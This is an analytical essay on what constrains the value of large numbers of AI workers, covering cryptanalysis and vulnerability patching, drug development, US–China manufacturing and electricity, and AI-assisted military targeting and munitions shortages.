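The easy attack was against HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team designed HAWK to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. A group of Claude agents, guided by one researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography, found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a 67-million-fold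 reduction, though larger versions remain impractical to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

Anyone can check this attack by running it. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server.

The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Claude found it in a week, but nobody can run it, because the attacker would need to have 2^105 chosen messages encrypted. Two researchers at Anthropic spent nearly a month working through the argument before they trusted it. At that rate, a search that produced one such result a week would need about eight researchers to check its results. The two researchers were new to the subject. Trained cryptographers would be faster, but there are few of them.

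Claude wrote about a billion tokens while developing the AES attack. At the 35 tokens a second assumed earlier, one copy would take 330 days to write that many. The 60 million AI workers in the example based on chip sales could write enough tokens for 180,000 such searches every day. Even if nearly all of those searches failed, cryptographers could not check the rest by hand.

### Finding flaws and repairing them

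Software flaws are also easy to verify, since a successful break-in proves that a flaw is real. Copies can search different programs at the same time, and the cost of success is falling quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. By December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded, but the newer of these two did so at a median cost of under $200. Real companies should be harder to attack, because the test had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards and a setup error gave them extra access.

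Repairing a software flaw takes longer than finding it, because someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, test it with other software and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic reports that language models now find so many flaws that the people who do this work struggle to keep up. AI workers can write fixes too, but a fix installed in a hurry may break the system it is meant to protect.

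The Associated Press describes this risk in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). During one week in November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. But organizations are racing to patch flaws that AI has found, and patching can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the NSA's outage.

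Suppose AI workers find 1,000 flaws a month in a company's systems, but its staff can safely install only 200 fixes in that time. Ten times as many AI workers might find 10,000 flaws, but the company would still fix 200. The additional workers would help only by showing which 200 matter most. But an attacker can use any flaw that remains, so additional AI workers are worth more to attackers than to defenders until defenders can install fixes faster.

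### One drug from idea to approval

Drug development has much longer waits. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly gave typical times and success rates for each stage:

| Stage | Years | Projects that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the chosen target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Pick the most promising type of molecule | 1.5 | 75% |
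| Improve it until it could be a drug | 2.0 | 85% |
| Test it in animals | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase II: first test of whether it works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

The whole process takes 13.5 years, and about one project in 24 succeeds. These figures imply that a drug entering human trials has a 12% chance of approval. Newer estimates range from 8% (the industry group BIO, 2021) to 14% (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019).

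Only part of this work happens on a computer. In the first three stages, for example, chemists design molecules on a screen but make and test them in a laboratory. If computer work accounts for half the time in those stages, half of the final review and a tenth of the human trials, eliminating that time would get the drug ready in 9.9 years, or 1.4 times as fast. If the first three stages and the review took no time, the animal tests and human trials would still take 7.5 years, and the drug would be ready 1.8 times as fast.

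Most of that gain needs only a moderate number of AI workers. Under the first set of assumptions, doing the computer work ten times faster would cut the total to 10.2 years. Doing it instantly would save about four more months.

Rentosertib, a lung disease drug that Insilico Medicine discovered with AI, fits this pattern. The company took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate for animal tests, compared with 4.5 years in the table. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by 98 milliliters in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters in the placebo group. This result is encouraging, but a larger trial has to confirm it. If all later stages took the usual time, saving three years at the start would shorten the whole process by 22%.

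AI could help more by reducing failures. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase I and 4 of 10 had passed Phase II. If those rates replaced the ones in the table, the same number of candidates would yield 1.9 times as many approved drugs, although none would arrive sooner. Most of that gain comes from Phase I, which mainly tests safety. Ten drugs in Phase II are too few to show whether AI also picks drugs that work better, since 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

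Regulators have also started using AI. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. That month it also announced a program to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two, mainly by having its experts assess an application together instead of passing it from office to office. Shortening the last stage in the table from 18 months to two would save 10% of the total time.

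Recruiting patients also slows trials. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests that AI could search health records for people who qualify. This would shorten recruitment, but doctors would still need to follow the patients for as long as the disease requires.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories could relieve the shortage of experiments, since robots can work through the night. But *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* cites the Stanford data scientist James Zou as saying that so far they mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing laboratories of this kind can also be prohibitively expensive.

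A startup called Capable says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To work that fast, Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the company built its own animal facility, had its experiments approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Only one of its platform's six parts designs drugs, and Blekhman concludes that the speedup came from the laboratory, not the AI. I think that understates the role of AI, because a company has little reason to keep veterinarians on standby unless it has a steady supply of designs to test.

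Most university scientists can't change their working environment like this. Blekhman notes that a successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many more months. Universities and funders could shorten some of these delays without new technology.

### Hands-on skill

Laboratory work also requires practice that written advice may not replace. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

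Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. AI helped with some steps. For example, 69% of the group with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. But the models often suggested wrong materials for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

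Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a sizable benefit. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice.

Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is a minor result, but the most interesting one for judging the value of extra copies. These people had as much advice as they could use, and they probably lacked skill or time at the bench.

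AI made a much larger difference when the biology was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of the questions correctly without AI and over 17% with it. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research within the past two years.

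The survey relied on respondents' impressions, and Hall notes that its online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. It also did not measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested, and a longer list would mean little if most were poor. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that many of them seem worth considering.

Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying the AI's output. Gamble points out that in the physical sciences, verifying the output often means running the experiment.

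Scientists also use AI least for the tasks where they most lack help. Collecting data takes up 29% of their working time but only 12% of their conversations with Anthropic's Claude, according to 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a Chinese account of an Anthropic study. In the sample studied in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

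Fields without laboratories have slow steps too. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 randomly chosen social scientists received Claude Code. Six months later, they had begun 14% more empirical projects than similar researchers who had not received it, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. The early steps sped up first, and the extra projects may still produce papers, since a social science paper can take years.

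### The fields compared

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could increase research output in each field. It compares three scenarios: everyone uses today's AI, AI does 75% of the work that isn't hands-on, and AI does 100% of that work. The table gives the estimates as reported by 新智元, with output shown as a multiple of its level without AI.

| Field | Today's AI | 75% of other work | All other work |
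|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 | about 8 | 15–16 |
| Statistics | 2.02 | 7 | 15–16 |
| Chemistry | 1.41 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Arts | 1.35 | | 15–16 |

Hands-on work takes up about 40% of research time in chemistry, biomedicine and materials science, but only about 4% in most fields. Art historians don't run slow experiments, yet today's AI helps them even less than it helps chemists. Their work depends on interpretation, which no computer can score, so developers can't easily train models on it. Even a field without experiments therefore needs a quick and reliable way to check work before it can benefit fully from AI.

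The limit of 16 comes from the study's assumptions that a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent takes 12 minutes to do an hour of human work. So $6 of AI replaces $95 of labor, a ratio of about 16. If AI cost half as much, the limit would be about 32.

Under the same assumptions, if the price of AI copies fell tenfold, the same budget would buy ten times as many. In a field with no hands-on work, output per dollar would then rise tenfold. For a field where 40% of the work is hands-on, Benjamin Jones's model of research with a σ of 0.5 gives 3.3 times today's output at the study's prices, which is within the range for chemistry. With AI ten times cheaper, output would be 5.0 times today's, an increase of only about half.

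These calculations measure output for a given budget. A laboratory can raise that output by spending its savings on more technicians, but this doesn't make any single experiment faster. Drug development would therefore mostly produce more drugs, with each taking almost as long as before. The tenfold figure for other fields also assumes that useful questions don't run out.

### Fewer experiments through better choices

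Amodei expects AI workers to ease the shortage of experiments by needing fewer of them. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that even where laboratory work sets the pace, AI can improve the design of the next experiment by comparing earlier results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could match.

In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, 22% to 35% of Claude's protein designs attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At the middle of each range, a laboratory would need to test 3.5 designs for each success instead of 8, so it could get more than twice as many successes from the same number of tests.

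Simple statistics can show whether this benefit comes from more AI workers or better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas, and a model ranks all available ideas by how promising they look. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, then:

*average gain from choosing = ρ × i × spread*

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's ranking and the truth, and the spread is the standard deviation of quality. The number i depends only on the fraction of ideas the laboratory tests, and is about 1.75 for the best tenth, 2.67 for the best hundredth and 3.37 for the best thousandth.

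| Ideas to choose from | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Gain at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 2.02 |

When ρ is 0.3, generating a hundred times as many ideas improves the choice slightly less than doubling the model's accuracy does. Scannell and Bosley (2016) reached a similar conclusion about drug discovery in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They calculated that raising the correlation between a screening test and results in patients by 0.1 can be worth as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. This favors the country with the better models over the one with more copies of the same model.

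But accuracy depends on data from past experiments. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, can replace months of laboratory work, but it was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century. There is no comparable record of how drugs behave in patients. Hall adds that larger and more complex experiments need more complex simulations, and that the data to train these simulations are hard to get.

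More AI copies can help create such data only if laboratories can run the experiments. A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out a related problem with Robin, an AI system that proposed a treatment for a common cause of blindness. The cells Robin had suggested for the experiment were hard to get, so the laboratory used more readily available ones.

Simulation can also replace some tests that the law has traditionally required. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs, partly in favor of computer models. If that plan covered all drugs and eliminated the animal stage, it would save one of the 13.5 years, and the human trials would still take six and a half years.

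## Industrial statistics: robots, factories and electricity in the United States and China

An AI worker that designs a better gearbox still needs a factory to make it. The United States has more AI workers, but China has more of the factories, robots and electricity needed to turn designs into goods.

| Input | United States | China | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $2.9 trillion | $4.7 trillion | 1.6 |
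| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | about 400,000 | about 2 million | 5 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 38,000 | 354,000 | 9.3 |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2024 | 307 | 166 | 0.5 |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,430 TWh | 10,575 TWh | 2.4 |
| Power capacity added, 2025 | 53 GW | about 540 GW | 10 |

The first row uses World Bank data, as given in TheGlobalEconomy.com's *China* and Trading Economics' *United States*. Value added is what factories earn from their products minus what they pay for materials and parts. The figures are in dollars at market exchange rates. Many goods sell for less in China, so the gap in physical output is probably wider than 1.6 to 1. China's share of world manufacturing has more than tripled since 2004 to about 28%, while the American share has fallen from 22% to 17% (Aris, 2026, *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*).

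The order may be different for manufacturing quality, with the United States ahead of China. *China becomes the world's fourth manufacturing power* (Li, 2025) describes an index from the Chinese Academy of Engineering in which American manufacturing scored 191 points for 2024, while Germany, China and Japan each scored between 120 and 140.

### Counting robots

Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. In 2025 their installations rose 20% and made up 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). American installations rose 11%, according to *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body whose members include robot makers.

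Until recently, China also seemed to lead in robots per worker. For 2023, the federation reported 470 robots per 10,000 factory workers in China and 295 in the United States. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, ameliakmichael calculated the workforce behind the Chinese figure. With 1.76 million robots in use, a density of 470 implies about 37 million workers, which is close to the number in a Chinese yearbook category that leaves out private and rural companies. A Chinese census that year counted 105 million factory employees and another 18 million self-employed workers. Dividing the number of robots by 105 million employees gives a density of 167 per 10,000.

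The International Federation of Robotics has since changed its method and puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024. The match with 167 is partly a coincidence, because China's stock had grown to about 2 million robots by then. Those figures imply about 120 million workers, so the federation now seems to count the self-employed as well. Robot density grew 17% in China in 2024 and about 4% in the United States. If both rates continued, China would catch up in about five years.

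The total number of robots matters more to the value of AI workers than the number per factory worker, because it determines how many machines AI could direct. China also has about 430 robots for every billion dollars of manufacturing value added, compared with about 140 in the United States. China has fewer robots per factory worker only because its factories employ so many people, who each produce about $39,000 of value added a year, compared with about $226,000 for an American factory worker.

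The Chinese counts deserve some caution. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) says the country made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, but Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) reports that factories worldwide installed only 603,000. Even if China had made all of those, 170,000 would be left over, so the bureau must define robots more broadly or count some that nobody installed. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, warn that subsidies for robot purchases give Chinese companies a reason to exaggerate how many they buy.

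### Humanoids and their parts

Most industrial robots are fixed arms that repeat one task. A humanoid robot could in principle use the same tools and doorways as a person, so an AI worker could direct it to do many different jobs. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, according to *Embodied AI* (2026), a report by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. That is fewer than four humanoids for every hundred industrial robots the country installed.

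MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker of humanoid robots, as saying that humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. They typically cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker, estimates that a humanoid pays off at 160,000 yuan, which is two years of a worker's wages at 80,000 yuan a year. That assumes the robot does as much work as a person. A robot half as efficient replaces only 40,000 yuan of labor a year, so to pay off in two years it would have to cost 80,000 yuan, or cost 160,000 yuan and work two shifts a day.

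Chinese robot makers have an advantage in parts because electric cars use many of the same ones, including batteries, cameras and sensors. China controls 63% of the key companies that supply parts for humanoid robots. These include makers of actuators, the motorized joints that move a robot, and producers of the rare earths used in the strong magnets in their motors. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

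Neither the United States nor China could easily build a large humanoid workforce alone, because both still have gaps in their supply chains. One German and two Japanese companies make 90% of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. A Chinese ranking of motors, gears, screws and sensors puts Japan first, China and Europe second and the United States third. The same ranking puts American companies ahead in computing and data processing, and most leading Chinese robot makers use chips or software from Nvidia.

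### Electricity for chips and for factories

Electricity limits both how many chips can run and how much the factories that would carry out the AI workers' plans can produce. In the production models, it is part of both X and K. Where electricity is scarce, a new data center may take it from the factories that would make its AI workers useful.

US electricity generation grew 2.8% in 2025 to a record, according to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025* (2026). China's grew 4.8% from a much larger base, adding about 480 terawatt-hours, four times the roughly 120 added in the United States.

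That is well below the tenfold gap in new capacity. About 80% of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce far less over a year than their rated capacity suggests. The American capacity figure, from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), also overstates new generation because 15 of the 53 gigawatts are batteries, which only store electricity. China also added about 90 gigawatts of thermal plants, mostly coal, which can supply power when solar and wind don't, although thermal generation fell slightly.

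The increase in China's electricity generation could run 55 gigawatts of equipment continuously. At the efficiency of Huawei's data center in Horinger, that could power about 26 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. A shortage of chips, rather than electricity, therefore limits how many AI workers China can run.

The American increase would supply about 14 gigawatts, enough to run 13 million H100-equivalents at the efficiency of a typical mix of Nvidia chips. If the American stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world's did, it would need about 24 gigawatts more. Newer chips do more computing per watt, which reduces the need, but homes and factories would also use some of the new supply. In November the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that generation by American power companies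 would grow 2.7% in 2026 and 1.2% in 2027.

Developers plan to add 86 gigawatts of American capacity in 2026, which would be a record.

### Permission and construction

A new American power plant needs the grid operator's agreement before it can connect, and the operator first studies whether the lines can carry the extra power. At the end of 2025, projects totaling 2,061 gigawatts were waiting in queues to connect, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study reported by the American Public Power Association. The typical project waited well over three years for an agreement and more than five before it began operating. In 2005, the typical wait in the queue was 20 months, according to Advanced Energy United (2026).

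Most of these projects will never be built. By the end of 2025, only 13% of the capacity proposed between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75%. They withdrew over 40% even of the capacity that had a signed agreement. If 13% of the current queue is built, it will add about 270 gigawatts, half of what China added in 2025 alone.

Several grid operators signed record amounts of new connection agreements in 2025, and waiting times fell in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Some operators now use AI to speed up their studies, an example of AI easing a bottleneck that limits AI. But faster studies don't provide the land, local permits, equipment, loans and electricity buyer that a project also needs.

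Getting permission for an American transmission line can take much longer than building it. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008 and started building in 2023. The wind farm it serves was due to open in 2026, so permission took about 15 years and construction, which wasn't especially slow, took about three. China's Changji–Guquan line is almost four times as long, and builders finished it in under four years, between 2016 and 2019.

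Nuclear plants can be delayed more by construction than by permits. The first of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took four years to license, from 2008 to 2012, and then ten years to build. China built Fuqing 5 in less than six years. Both reactors were the first of their design in their country. Vogtle lacked experienced builders and suppliers, so faster permits would have saved it little time.

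The gap between the two countries can be small for factories. Tesla delivered its first cars from Shanghai about 12 months after breaking ground, and from Texas after about 21 months. These are prominent projects, not national averages, but they suggest that the United States could close much of the gap in power lines by changing its rules, but would have to rebuild an industry to close the gap in reactors.

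### Is a Chinese AI worker worth more?

If robots and factories are complements to AI workers, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, then China's physical base makes each of its AI workers more valuable. If we divide the earlier example's 60 million AI workers according to each country's share of compute, the United States has about 110 for every industrial robot and China has three. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth.

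The CES formula can separate the effect of the physical base from the effect of simply having fewer copies. Suppose the United States has seven times as many AI workers, China has 1.6 times as much of everything they work with, and the two are otherwise alike. With an s of one-third and a σ of 0.5, the value of one more copy in China compares with its value in the United States as follows:

| Cognitive work that China's copies do | Effect of fewer copies | Effect of the physical base | Combined |
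|---|---|---|---|
| 1% as much as people do | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| All of it | 25 times | 1.8 times | 44 times |

While AI does little of the work, China's physical base accounts for nearly all of the difference in value between a Chinese and an American AI worker. Once AI does more of the work, China's shortage of AI workers accounts for most of it, and a country gains nothing from such a shortage. Total output is 5% higher in the United States even in the second row, and 40% higher if σ is 1. So a Chinese AI worker can be worth far more than an American one even though China's AI workforce as a whole produces less.

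A large stock of robots may also improve the AI itself. Robots need records of movement and touch to learn from, and these are far scarcer on the internet than text. Grant-Chapman and colleagues argue that Chinese companies have a decisive lead in collecting such data because they use so many robots. This advantage could matter more than the fixed ratio in the example, since better models raise the value of every copy. But most existing robots repeat the same few movements, so a model may learn little about new tasks from their data.

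That narrowness is also the main weakness of the argument. Robots are worth using where work is repetitive, the surroundings are predictable and volumes are large. Three industries (electronics, cars, and metal and machinery) installed 72% of China's new robots in 2025. An AI worker adds little to a welding arm that already makes the same weld all day, however many such arms there are. Installations rose 86% in food and drink and 29% in textiles in 2024, which suggested that robots were spreading to new industries, but in 2025 they fell 37% and 92% respectively, according to Popa.

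China may also have more factories than it can use. Its larger industrial companies ran at 74.4% of capacity in 2025, and their prices fell by 2.6%. A similar rate of use is normal in the United States, so that rate alone is weak evidence of excess capacity, but the falling prices suggest that many Chinese manufacturers need customers more than machines. AI workers could still cut these manufacturers' costs. Spare capacity would be worth much more in wartime, when the government buys whatever factories can make.

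The United States can also use factories in other countries. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, still produced 58% of the world's output in advanced industries in 2022, down from 64% in 2012, according to the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026). An American company can send a design to a plant in Japan or Germany as easily as to one in Ohio. However, these countries have their own uses for their factories, and American tariffs make their products more expensive.

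Most American output doesn't come from factories. Manufacturing accounts for just over 10% of the American economy and 27% of China's, according to Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*. A shortage of robots hardly limits AI workers in law, finance or software. But services also make up 58% of China's economy, and they include surgery, child care and restaurants, where someone has to be present. The American advantage is in services that people can perform at a computer, a smaller category than services as a whole.

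### Machines in place and output gained

None of these figures measures how much AI adds to a factory's output. A robot counts the same in the statistics whether an AI model controls it or it runs a program written in 2015. We need output data from factories before and after they adopted AI, and from similar factories that did not, to measure its effect.

The study by McElheran and colleagues comes closest to measuring AI's effect in factories, and it found that productivity fell at first, but its data end in 2021, before today's AI workers existed. Chinese results look better but are harder to interpret. According to Grant-Chapman and colleagues, a car plant that Chang'an opened in Chongqing in 2024 has over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and makes a car every 60 seconds, and its costs are 20% lower than with traditional methods. Any new plant with a better layout and newer tools would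 achieve some of that saving, and much of the rest would come from ordinary robots. Chang'an could measure AI's contribution by introducing it on production lines in random order and comparing output and defects between the lines that have it and those still waiting.

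## Wartime records: sensors, platforms and munitions

An AI worker can find a missile launcher in a satellite photograph. Someone then has to approve a strike, and an aircraft or ship has to be in range with a weapon to spare. The work from detection to strike has five steps:

| Step | What happens | What more AI workers can do | What they still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Satellites, drones and radars collect data | Choose where to look | Sensors |
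| Identify | Analysts work out what the data show | Study far more images and signals | Recent data |
| Decide | A commander picks a target and a weapon | Compare options and check records | A person with authority |
| Deliver | An aircraft, ship or launcher fires | Plan routes and supplies | Launchers and munitions |
| Assess | Analysts check the result | Compare images from before and after | New images |

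Identification is the easiest task to scale up with AI workers. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

The main American system for this work is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines data from well over a hundred sources on one map, marks possible targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a celebrated targeting team from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

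The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

Munitions were probably not the only reason for the slowdown. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) describes months of preparation, so planners could have chosen many of the first day's targets in advance. But the lower pace shows why adding analysts may not increase the number of strikes. If aircraft can deliver 400 strikes a day and analysts already find 1,000 targets, ten times as many analysts can improve the choice of targets but can't increase the number of strikes.

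Maven's contribution is hard to judge. Palantir's technology chief said AI had made the operation "substantially more productive", according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), but Palantir sells the system. Palantir and the Pentagon both declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The building had once been part of a military site. The strike killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war.

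Press accounts citing American officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision.

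In March, the Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, gave an account of the investigation in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026). Without the original report, nobody outside the Pentagon can check that account or establish what part AI played.

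The strike does show how much depends on verification, which gets harder as the number of targets grows. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had to approve 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes of working time per target. A staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours. The number of people who checked targets in Iran is not public, but companies face the same limit when too few people review AI's work.

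More copies of an AI model could compare every planned target with recent images and lists of schools and hospitals, which a small staff has no time to do by hand. They would need the recent images, because they would not correct an outdated record if they all relied on it. Commanders would also have to act on the warnings. If officers ignored the warnings they already had, as the press accounts suggest, more warnings might not have saved the school.

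### Missiles used and missiles built

By June 29 the war had cost the United States an estimated $33.4 billion, including $22.3 billion for munitions, according to a report by the Defense Department's Inspector General. The report also found "strategic inventory shortfalls" and bottlenecks in resupply, as quoted in CBS News' *Defense Department's inspector says U.S. is facing munition shortfall*.

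Stock levels are secret, so CSIS estimates them from budget documents and reported use. The table's figures for use are CSIS estimates, as given in J News Network's *Iran war drained key U.S. missile stockpiles and created a range problem* (2026) and CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. The replacement times come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*.

| Munition | Purpose | Share of prewar stock used | Return to prewar stock |
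|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Stops aircraft and missiles | Two-thirds | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | Stops ballistic missiles at high altitude | Half | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Stop missiles from ships | One-third | Early 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Hits ground targets from ships | One-third | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | Hits ground targets from aircraft | One-third | Mid-2027 or sooner |

The replacement dates are from May, before fighting resumed in July, so some have probably slipped. Estimates of use also differ. Xinhua's *U.S. military exhausts nearly 80 pct of interceptors* (2026) cites a CNN report that the military had used nearly four-fifths of its THAAD interceptors and half of its Patriots. A few days earlier, CSIS had estimated that THAAD stocks had fallen by only 38%, according to Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts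 say* (2026).

According to CSIS figures in Small Wars Journal, American forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors in the first 39 days, or about 27 to 37 a day. Factories make about 650 a year, fewer than two a day, and half of those go to allies. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030.

With current production methods, AI workers can do little to shorten this wait. For the JASSMs in the 2027 budget, Park expects six months to negotiate a contract, 36 months until the first delivery and 11 months to deliver the rest. If AI negotiated the contract instantly, the last missile would arrive after 47 months instead of 53, only 11% sooner.

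More money does not help quickly either. As Park puts it, "the problem today isn't money; it's time." Even a new factory may not deliver on schedule. *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026) describes an inspector general's report on a Texas plant that had produced none of the parts it was meant to supply.

The shortage may already have affected the war. President Trump reportedly called off a major attack in July because of a lack of interceptors, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (2026), though the administration has at times denied any shortage. JINSA's *July 2026 Munitions Report* (2026) cites a US official who said that month that there were too few munitions to "safely sustain operations" in a wider war. CSIS still thinks the United States has enough to fight Iran, but CSIS has "great concern" about a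 war with China. A government can have enough missiles to keep fighting and still hold them back in case it needs them elsewhere.

### Cheaper weapons

A missile shortage limits the value of AI targeting less when other weapons can replace the missile. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* reports that American forces mostly switched to guided bombs after destroying much of Iran's air defense. A bomb with a guidance kit costs less than $100,000 and delivers the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM cruise missile. For these targets, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two weapons was high, so AI analysts could stay useful as cruise missile stocks ran down.

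But most of the plentiful alternatives have ranges under 300 miles (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*). Aircraft that carry them have to fly closer to the enemy, which would be much more dangerous against China. CSIS finds no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and Standard Missiles for stopping ballistic missiles, so σ is close to zero there.

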